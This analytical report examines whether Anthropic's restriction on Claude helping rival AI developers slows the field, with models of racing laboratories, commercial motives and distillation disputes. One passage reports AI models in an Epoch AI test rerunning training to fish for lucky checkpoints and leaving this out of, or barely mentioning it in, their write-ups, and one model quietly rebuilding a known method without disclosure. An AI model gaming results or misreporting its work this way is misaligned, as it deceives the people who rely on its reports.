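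She also argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each supplies half of the growth and compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods supply two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because the easy discoveries would run out sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12.

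A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the earlier arithmetic. If researchers kept to the same mix of work, AI would have to save at least 90 percent of their time. Yet in June Anthropic still found its model weak at research judgment. The internal models may have improved a great deal since then, or researchers may have shifted towards work that AI does well. The benchmarks may also exaggerate the progress, or AI may have caused less of it than METR believes. The staff reports don't settle the question, because they are the kind of evidence that METR criticised in February.

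Even so, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling would rule out the strongest view of bottlenecks, on which extra research labour achieves little without more computing power. He still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress later.

### Writing code, running experiments and choosing directions

The evidence is strongest for writing code. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR tracks models' coding ability by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based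 tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Time horizon estimates for individual models can be very uncertain. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that in June METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider the figure robust. METR has since added much longer tasks. Even a precise time horizon would measure what a model can do alone on a set task, not how much it speeds up a laboratory's research.

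AI has done better at running single experiments than at longer research projects. Anthropic describes a fairly typical session in which a researcher wanted to test a new way of steering a model. Claude read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results, mostly without trouble. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) covers a longer test by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. CRUX gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, then had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

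In October, Epoch AI set a stricter test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch corrected for this and left out gains from mere repetition. Fable 5's method achieved 2 percent, too little to count as an improvement, according to Epoch's full report of the same name (Owen, 2026).

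Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory that used either model this way would have had to check every result.

Anthropic's safeguard was probably not the main reason for Fable 5's low score, even though the task was AI research. Anthropic's published examples of restricted work do not include post-training, and the testers could have noticed a visible block or change of model. Sol, an OpenAI model that Anthropic's classifiers do not affect, also fell far short. Still, only a count of requests blocked or rerouted during the test could rule out any effect.

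The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. So carrying out the idea was hard, as well as coming up with it.

AI shows little sign of speeding up the choice of research directions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good one. The Decoder, however, reports that Anthropic says humans make only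 a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That percentage doesn't measure how important each decision is, and one choice about what to build next can matter more than hundreds about which setting to test.

Anthropic mostly withholds the kind of help that has the best evidence behind it. Writing kernels and building training infrastructure are engineering tasks, and a faster kernel is easy to verify. It is less certain how much that help is worth to a customer, because METR measured Anthropic's own staff, who have plenty of chips and access to models that nobody else can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one of these models, known only as "Model 2", appeared to be stronger than Mythos, and that as of August Anthropic had no plan to release it. A more direct test of the policy would compare outside developers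 using Fable 5 with similar developers using the Opus model that replaces it.

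## Would denying this help to outsiders slow the field, or only the followers?

If such a comparison found that developers using Fable 5 built better models noticeably sooner, blocking that use would slow them down. But AI development as a whole might not slow much, or become safer, because Anthropic would go on using its own best models.

### The acceleration argument

Anthropic gave its reasoning in the "Acceleration dynamics" section of its February 2026 Risk Report, four months before it released Fable 5. It argued that even if it kept the risks of its own models low, it might be helping other developers build equally powerful systems sooner, without comparable safeguards. Any harm would then come from a model that Anthropic had not trained and could not monitor or shut down.

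The argument for restricting help is most persuasive when it concerns the order in which developers reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it tries to make safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy. A developer that reaches a dangerous level a year after Anthropic could adopt whatever safeguards Anthropic had worked out in that year. It would lose that chance if Claude's help let it reach that level at the same time as Anthropic. Restricting help could therefore work without slowing the whole field, as long as it kept less careful developers behind for long enough.

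The argument requires that Claude give outsiders substantial help, which the evidence on engineering work makes plausible, and that this help matter compared with Anthropic's other effects on its competitors. The Risk Report lists three such effects: developers may distil Claude, they may obtain or infer Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic's success attracts investment and leads suppliers to provide more computing power. The list doesn't include customers using Claude as a research assistant, although Anthropic cites this section of the report as the motive for the Fable 5 safeguard. The omission doesn't make the newer worry wrong. But the safeguard does nothing about the investment that a successful launch attracts, so the launch could still speed up Anthropic's rivals even if the classifier slows them.

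The developers who lose the help must also be less careful than Anthropic. A classifier that reads requests can't identify them, because a question about speeding up a training run looks much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic responds that the classifier mainly affects developers who would break its terms. Those developers may well be careless about safety too, but Anthropic gives no evidence of a connection. Some rivals have also made safety commitments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so signing it proves little. But Anthropic's published rules for the classifier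 make no exception even for a rival that fully complies with the accord.

The safety argument for restricting help also depends on slower progress being safer, and Anthropic says it "isn't obvious" whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall. In a footnote, it says that faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to improve safeguards through use, and for society to adapt and regulate. But speed could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It could also mean that advanced AI arrives while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could accelerate even more.

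### Howard's objection and the replies

In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard suggested that if the goal is to slow recursive self-improvement, the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. He thought Anthropic had chosen the reverse, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard did not himself want to slow AI down and would rather open it up to as many people as possible, but he thought a leading laboratory that calls for a slowdown should begin with its own staff.

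Howard's claim that the frontier would stand still "by definition" under his rule is too strong. The second-placed laboratory could use the best model to overtake the first, and would then have to stop using its own while the others caught up, so the frontier would still advance as laboratories took turns in the lead. The rule would keep developers close together more reliably than it would stop them, and it would give each of them a reason to keep its best model off the rankings. His criticism of Anthropic doesn't depend on this rule, because a limit on customers doesn't stop the leader's own research, and the leader's next model is what moves the frontier.

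*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to refuse to help rivals, whether its motive is safety or competition. Even if Anthropic has that right, refusing might not slow AI research.

A more direct reply is that a lead would let a careful company slow down later. With rivals close behind, Anthropic could lose its position by pausing, whereas a company a year ahead could use some of that year for testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that effectively slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing". Its conduct so far gives this reply little support. In August Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, even though it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".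 It had no plan to release Model 2, but withholding a product does not in itself slow the research behind the next one. In the February report, Anthropic listed the benefits of staying at the frontier and wrote that it would not preserve its position "at all costs", but it did not say how large a lead it would need to slow down.

Anthropic's defenders can also answer that Howard focuses on the wrong measure. The danger may depend less on how capable the best model is than on how many developers have passed a dangerous level of capability and how careless they are. If so, a policy that delays careless developers does some good even if it doesn't slow the frontier. The delay is temporary, but its benefit can last if better safeguards or binding rules arrive in the meantime.

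### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the leader's own work advances its AI capability by 1.8 arbitrary units a year. Its rivals advance by 1.6 units a year with the leader's newest model and by 1.4 with the fallback. A tenth of the rivals' progress spills over to the leader through publications, software and people changing jobs. The leader starts 5 units short of a dangerous level of capability, and the rivals start half a unit behind the leader.

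| | Rivals have the newest model | Rivals have the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' pace, units a year | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Leader's pace, units a year | 1.8 + 0.16 = 1.96 | 1.8 + 0.14 = 1.94 |
| Growth of the gap, units a year | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Leader reaches the dangerous level after | 2.55 years | 2.58 years |
| Rivals reach it after | 3.44 years | 3.93 years |

The rivals slow by an eighth and the leader by about 1 percent, so the gap between them grows 50 percent faster. The first dangerous model arrives about ten days later, and the rivals' models about six months later. Howard is right here about the gap and about the frontier, which hardly slows, and Anthropic is right that the followers arrive later.

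The restriction increases the leader's lead over its rivals in reaching the dangerous level from about 11 months to about 16. If the leader spent the additional five and a half months on safety before crossing that level, it would cross later too, and would be no worse off against its rivals than without the restriction. If it continues at full speed, the restriction only gives it a longer lead.

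A larger spillover would not change the pattern. Even if all of the rivals' progress reached the leader, the leader's pace would fall only from 3.4 to 3.2, or 6 percent, less than half of the rivals' proportional loss. If Anthropic were not the leader, refusing access to Claude would still mainly slow those further behind, because a company with a better model of its own would lose little.

### What a refused developer uses instead

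The results in the illustration all follow from the difference between 1.6 and 1.4, which depends on how capable the fallback model is. The classifier only determines who gets that weaker model. If a better fallback let the rivals move at 1.55, they would lose 3 percent of their pace instead of 12.5 percent, and the leader would lose almost nothing.

Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other frontier models at launch. But Anthropic sends flagged requests in its apps to the most recent Opus model, which became Opus 5 on 24 July. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic rates the new model's abilities in AI R&D as comparable to those of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reported that Opus 5 beat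 Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks at about half the cost. Because Opus 5 has no fallback for frontier LLM development, a developer that Anthropic had refused in June could get nearly the same help 45 days later by choosing a different Claude model. The restriction became somewhat more effective again in September, when Anthropic released better models with the classifier attached.

A restriction can still matter when the fallback is a newer model. Anthropic now also sends some biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and it says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this makes Fable not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic has published no similar judgement about AI development, where its own rating suggests a smaller loss.

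Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and Anthropic lets them edit the message and try again on Fable 5. This helps people whom the classifier flagged by mistake, but it also helps a competitor willing to reword its questions.

A developer refused by Anthropic can switch to another company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Fable 5 in Epoch AI's October test. Open-weight models also limit how much a refusal can slow a developer down. In December 2026, the best of them were about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmarks. General benchmarks may understate the gap in AI R&D, and running such a model takes a lot of hardware, but a company that trains frontier models already has the hardware.

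One vendor's refusal therefore sets a rival back by the difference between that vendor's best model and the best alternative the rival can get, whether that is an older Claude, a competitor's model or a downloaded one. At that point the difference was probably months of model progress at most. The setback would be larger only if several vendors refused the same requests and the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing or fell further behind.

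### Two models of competing developers

The illustration gives each developer a fixed pace, but real developers respond to each other. Two mathematical models from 2026 treat these responses differently. Neither includes a company that withholds its AI from customers, but both help show when withholding it might matter.

Gan, an economist, models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all three, so each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates.

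The model adds up the monthly danger of catastrophe over the whole period into a total hazard. A competing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ measures how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825. If the three decided together, the threshold would be just *r*, 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize whatever speed they agree on. Competing laboratories therefore use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common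 rule, they use 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan then has one laboratory slow to 0.06 percent on its own. The other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule's. A leader that slowed alone would therefore do some good, but most of the danger would remain. If the prize were small enough, though, the other two would speed up in response to a slight slowdown by one laboratory. Gan's laboratories start level and never change speed, so the model can't show whether a company that is already ahead could safely give up part of its lead.

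The idea that fewer competitors means less danger has more support. With two laboratories instead of three, research's share of computing power falls to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. But this would require the restriction to drive a rival out of the race, and a weaker assistant is unlikely to do that to a large company.

In this model, delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, extra months only lengthen exposure to dangerous systems. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, six more months of safety research lower the hazard at any later level of capability by about 40 percent, and ten more days lower it by about 3 percent. The restriction in the illustration delayed the followers by six months and the leader by ten days, which suggests that the policy helps much more if the danger comes mainly from the followers.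 That benefit also depends on the followers having access to the safety research done while they were behind.

The other model, from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), includes only improvements that lead to further improvements, without catastrophes or prizes. A developer's improvement loop has a reproduction number, χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how much a more capable AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if this number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1.

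Developers also learn from each other, so a group can have a number above 1 even if each member's own number is below it. Suppose two developers each have 0.7 on their own and pass 0.4 to each other. The group's number is 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 1.1. If one of them cuts what it passes on to 0.1, the group's number falls to 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the group no longer amplifies its own progress. This is the strongest case for withholding help in either model, because restricting outsiders could slow everyone, including the company that imposed the restriction.

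Withholding help works only while every developer's own number is below 1. If the leader's internal loop has reached 1, the group's number can't fall below 1, whatever the leader withholds from others. In Burtsev's scenario of closed laboratories, the leader starts at exactly 1.

Burtsev compares that scenario with two others. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a chosen level of broad competence, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a considerably higher level.

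| Scenario | Research effort | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem that shares a great deal | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In Burtsev's model, the open ecosystem reaches both levels sooner than the closed laboratories, even with a fifth less research effort. Gan finds that openness would instead slow the field. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race and would all slow to the pace of the common rule. The models disagree because Gan lets developers choose their speed, so openness removes the incentive to hurry, while Burtsev fixes research effort in advance, so openness makes that effort more productive. Real openness would probably have both effects. It would also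 be incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, since companies publish late, keep some work private and can't keep published findings from foreign rivals. Access to Fable 5 is an even weaker kind of openness, because it gives outsiders a tool without the methods behind it.

Both sets of numbers rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real AI companies. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the discount rate, the prize's share and a doubling of computing power every six months. Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share and chose κ to reproduce it. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for laboratories to go that fast, but it can't be evidence that competition pushes them to that speed. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the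 benefit of a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Burtsev set the background pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any self-improvement, in line with surveys of expert opinion. The half-year delay before an improvement feeds back into research is a plausible guess. In the table, the open ecosystem has this delay, the closed laboratories have a shorter one, and the competing blocs have a longer one. Burtsev states that existing evidence is not enough to determine the gain or how fast research gets harder, and that the amounts developers pass to each other are illustrative.

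The two models also can't show whether it is safer for a careful company to be ahead of a careless one, which is the premise Anthropic most needs. Gan's model treats all laboratories as equally dangerous at a given speed, and Burtsev's doesn't include danger at all.

### Concentration of power

The larger gap that Howard complained about can be a safety problem in itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead big enough for its owner to take control over everyone else. The paper is mainly about states, but its definition includes companies. Even if the AI did exactly what it was told, the owner could use this advantage to dominate others, and rivals who saw it coming might start a war to prevent it, especially if the leader could not credibly promise to hold back.

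Supporters of seeking a lead share the same fear, but if somebody is going to gain that much power, they would rather it were a democracy than an authoritarian state. They also expect large benefits from advanced AI, and argue that safety researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this for the sake of argument, but think that racing sacrifices safety for speed and makes others more likely to race too. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence. They also doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate the rest. If they are right, a lead is both less dangerous and less useful for protecting anyone.

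The US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, so a technical lead didn't put Anthropic beyond political control. But that control would also let the government itself use the lead.

The harm to outside researchers doesn't depend on anyone seizing power. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said concentrating these abilities slows science and is "net negative for humanity". Nathan Lambert called the original policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". His step from science to safety makes sense if safety depends on outsiders checking leading companies' claims, because people without comparable tools are less able to find a mistake in a frontier model or reproduce a safety result.

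There is also a safety case for concentration. Every additional developer with a dangerous model is another place where an accident, a theft or deliberate misuse could happen. When Gan gives each laboratory its own fixed amount of danger, the total risk still rises with each laboratory added, up to five. A government could also inspect two companies more thoroughly than twenty.

This favours a small number of developers who are open to inspection, but restricting customers does not open a developer to inspection. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic came closer to doing so, although the public saw only a redacted account.

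## What commercial reasons do developers have to refuse help to rivals?

A restriction that slows rivals more than it slows the leading developer is worth money to the leader, whether or not it improves safety. Refusing a customer means giving up revenue, but some of a developer's customers are also its competitors, and selling to them can cost the developer more than they pay.

### Selling to competitors

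Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products on them. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), the three held almost 90 percent of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, and Anthropic alone held 40 percent. Their models are becoming hard to tell apart, which limits what they can charge, and they have huge data centres to pay for. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10 percent return. The three companies have therefore moved into applications, where they hope for better margins.

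AI developers can end up competing with their own customers, as Anthropic did in coding tools. Cursor built its programming tool largely on Claude and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched a rival tool, Claude Code. Anthropic, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal shares of the market. Brookings warns that a company that supplies its rivals may degrade or deny their service while keeping full access for itself. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple have all faced accusations of favouring their own products on platforms that other companies depend on.

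Cursor needs somebody's model to have a product. A rival laboratory has its own model, and may buy access to another developer's to compare the two or help its engineers write code. The revenue from selling that access may be small compared with the business the seller could lose if the rival launches a better model sooner.

### When refusing a customer pays

Suppose a rival laboratory spends $100 million a year on a developer's best model, and serving it costs the developer $40 million. The sale earns the developer $60 million. But the help also brings the rival's next model to market three months sooner, and each of those months costs the developer $30 million in lost profit. The developer loses $90 million to earn $60 million, so it would be $30 million better off refusing. (All these figures are invented.)

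Refusing can lose the developer money if the rival has a good alternative. If the rival can switch to another supplier and launch only one month later, refusing protects $30 million of profit but gives up $60 million from the sale, so the developer should sell. With these numbers, refusing pays only if it delays the rival by more than two months.

Refusals can also drive away customers who aren't rivals. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running finished models on chips). If mistakes like this cost the developer in the example $20 million in profit, its gain from refusing would fall from $30 million to $10 million.

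The developer could try charging the rival more instead. It would need at least $130 million to cover the $40 million cost of service and the $90 million in lost profit. The rival would pay that only if launching three months sooner were worth at least that much to it. Often it wouldn't be, because competition between similar models lowers prices, so part of the developer's lost profit goes to customers rather than to the rival. The developer would also have to know what each buyer was working on to charge rivals a higher price.

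Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A company that sells below cost to beat a rival loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. Raising the rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. A rival that has to hire more engineers or launch later competes less hard, so the first company can keep more customers or charge them more, and the people who buy AI bear much of the cost.

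If investors value Anthropic partly for its lead over rivals, even a small threat to that lead matters more than losing a customer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation of $965 billion. One percent of that is $9.65 billion, probably far more than any rival laboratory would spend on Claude.

A developer that refuses to help rivals would make the same commercial gain even if it cared only about safety, so the gain doesn't show why it refused. But because of that gain, the refusal is only weak evidence that the developer is willing to put safety before profit.

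### The no-compete clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had no-compete clauses, which forbid customers to use their models to build competing products. Anthropic's clause is in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses and developers. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a record from the archive site ConductAtlas, dates the text to 17 June 2025 and shows it still in place on 21 October 2026. OpenAI's clause for business customers is in its *Services Agreement*. Its consumer terms, effective 1 January 2026, also forbid using output to develop competing models, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*. Google's clause is in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which took effect on 23 March 2026.

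| | What business customers may not do | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use Claude to build any competing product or service, train competing models or resell access; help anyone else do so | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| OpenAI | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | A "Permitted Exception" |
| Google | Use the services to develop models that compete with them, such as the Gemini API | None in the clause |

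Anthropic's clause is the broadest because it covers products as well as models. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply it to a coding, legal or financial application built on Claude. A customer that changed nothing about its business could also come under the clause if Anthropic entered its market.

Under OpenAI's clause, a training script written by its model counts as output. An engineer who uses that script to build a competing model breaks the rule, as does one who trains a competing model on ChatGPT's answers. All three clauses therefore cover engineering help as well as distillation.

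The clauses apply to customers that compete with the developer, regardless of how dangerous their models might be. They therefore restrict a rival with excellent safeguards but not a careless company in another business.

Developers have also loosened these rules over time. Under Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), customers could not use the services to develop machine-learning models. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* let customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and also train models that sort or classify data if they didn't distribute them. Meta's 2023 licence for the open-weight model Llama 2 barred people from using the model to improve other language models. Meta went further than the others a year later, when it dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 and asked developers to put "Llama" at the start of their models' names.

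### Would a court enforce them?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

A developer probably has no copyright in what its model writes, because US copyright generally requires a human author. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign any rights they do have in the output to the customer. A developer that can't sue for copyright infringement would have to rely on its contract with the customer.

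Federal copyright law overrides some contract claims, under a doctrine called preemption, to stop companies from creating private copyrights that Congress chose not to grant. American courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a restriction on the use of an uncopyrighted database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In 2022, another appeals court ruled against Genius, a website that had used its terms to try to stop Google from copying song lyrics Genius did not own. Henderson and Lemley think that a ban on training competing models on a chatbot's answers is very similar to Genius's restriction, and that restrictions on competition are the terms most likely to fail.

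Contracts also don't bind outsiders. If a user posts chatbot conversations online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to anything. This gap still mattered in September 2026, when US developers were warning the authorities about distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that direct attacks might be simple enough to stop, but that preventing companies from buying other people's conversations was harder.

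The preemption argument is mainly about copying, so it is less clear how it would apply to an engineer who asks Claude to find a fault in a training run. That engineer might have a stronger objection to Anthropic providing the service only to customers who agree not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts are more wary of such conditions than of a plain refusal to sell, so the issue is partly one of competition law.

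In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools. They did not study no-compete clauses, but they note that US courts treat online terms as contracts, so customers can't expect to escape a clause just because they never read it. They cite earlier research showing that legally void terms can still deter people. A no-compete clause may therefore discourage a small company that can't afford to find out whether it is valid.

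Anthropic's contract would limit what it could win from a customer that built a competing model. Neither side can claim lost profits, which would be the main harm, and each side's liability is generally capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic could still ask for an order to stop the conduct, but a claim for damages would go to arbitration, which is usually private and wouldn't set a precedent for other customers.

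However, Anthropic's terms let it suspend, without going to court, any customer it reasonably believes has broken the clause. Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical measures than on doubtful contract terms, and the Fable 5 safeguard is one such measure. A classifier is more valuable to the company if the clause is hard to enforce in court.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic was cutting off competitors a year before it released Fable 5. The first well-known case was Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran on Claude. In June 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the startup's access. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings adds that Anthropic was building up Claude Code at the time and competing with Windsurf for customers. Anthropic's stated reason concerned who would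 own Windsurf, and it did not suggest that the startup had done anything dangerous.

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Such comparisons can help a developer make its model safer, but the developer also learns from them where a competitor is ahead.

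The case most like the Fable 5 restriction came in January 2026, when Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had been getting engineering help from Claude through Cursor, another company's product, to train and test its own model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later admitted that the company was "not perfectly good at preventing" others from using its models internally.

Anthropic gave competitive reasons for cutting off Windsurf and OpenAI. In June 2026 it gave a safety reason for withholding the kind of help that xAI had been getting. The safety reason may have been sincere, because Claude had become much more useful for AI research by then. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to refuse rivals before it launched the safeguard, and it still had that reason at launch.

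### Chinese companies and national security

In September 2025 Anthropic closed Claude to companies under Chinese control, even those based elsewhere. It had never officially sold Claude in China. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude is banned there because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it also withholds Claude from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries for national security reasons. It fears that foreign laboratories could put what they take from American models into military, intelligence and surveillance systems.

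An Anthropic spokesperson defended the Fable 5 limits with a similar argument, according to *Anthropic Reveals Hidden AI Limits After Developer Outcry*. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies have better chips and software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic does not want Claude to erode that advantage, for example "by optimizing chips developed by adversaries". This would explain why Anthropic's current examples of restricted work include kernels for non-standard chips.

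The ban on Chinese-controlled companies fits this purpose well, because it depends on who owns the customer. The Fable 5 classifier fits less well, since it also flags requests from American laboratories. Anthropic could answer that it often can't tell who is asking. The Next Web, citing the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes resellers on Taobao and Telegram who offer Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the list price. A filter based on the request can stop customers who have hidden their identity. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible now" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work.

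Anthropic lists verification programmes for security and life-science organisations but none for American AI laboratories. National security doesn't explain the omission, because such a programme could admit those laboratories without helping an adversary.

### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

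Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network used more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the copying among unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could lead to a finished answer. A student model trained on such text learns from worked solutions as well as final answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

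Anthropic said it had identified the three laboratories with high confidence, using internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Some of the information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect outputs.

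Nathan Lambert was not fully convinced, and wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic had not been open enough about the facts or about why it could not prevent the copying. He guessed that reasoning models may have such a strong tendency to reveal their reasoning that a developer can't suppress it completely without making the model less intelligent. Anthropic would then have to choose between protecting its work and selling the best product it could. This would apply only if the Chinese laboratories were extracting hidden reasoning. If they were merely paying for ordinary answers, Lambert had little sympathy for developers who wanted governments to step in, even though the laboratories were breaking the terms of service.

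His complaint about transparency is fair. Anthropic published its conclusions and described its methods, but outsiders can't check who sent the requests without the underlying records. OpenAI's accusation makes the general account more believable, though OpenAI competes with the same laboratories.

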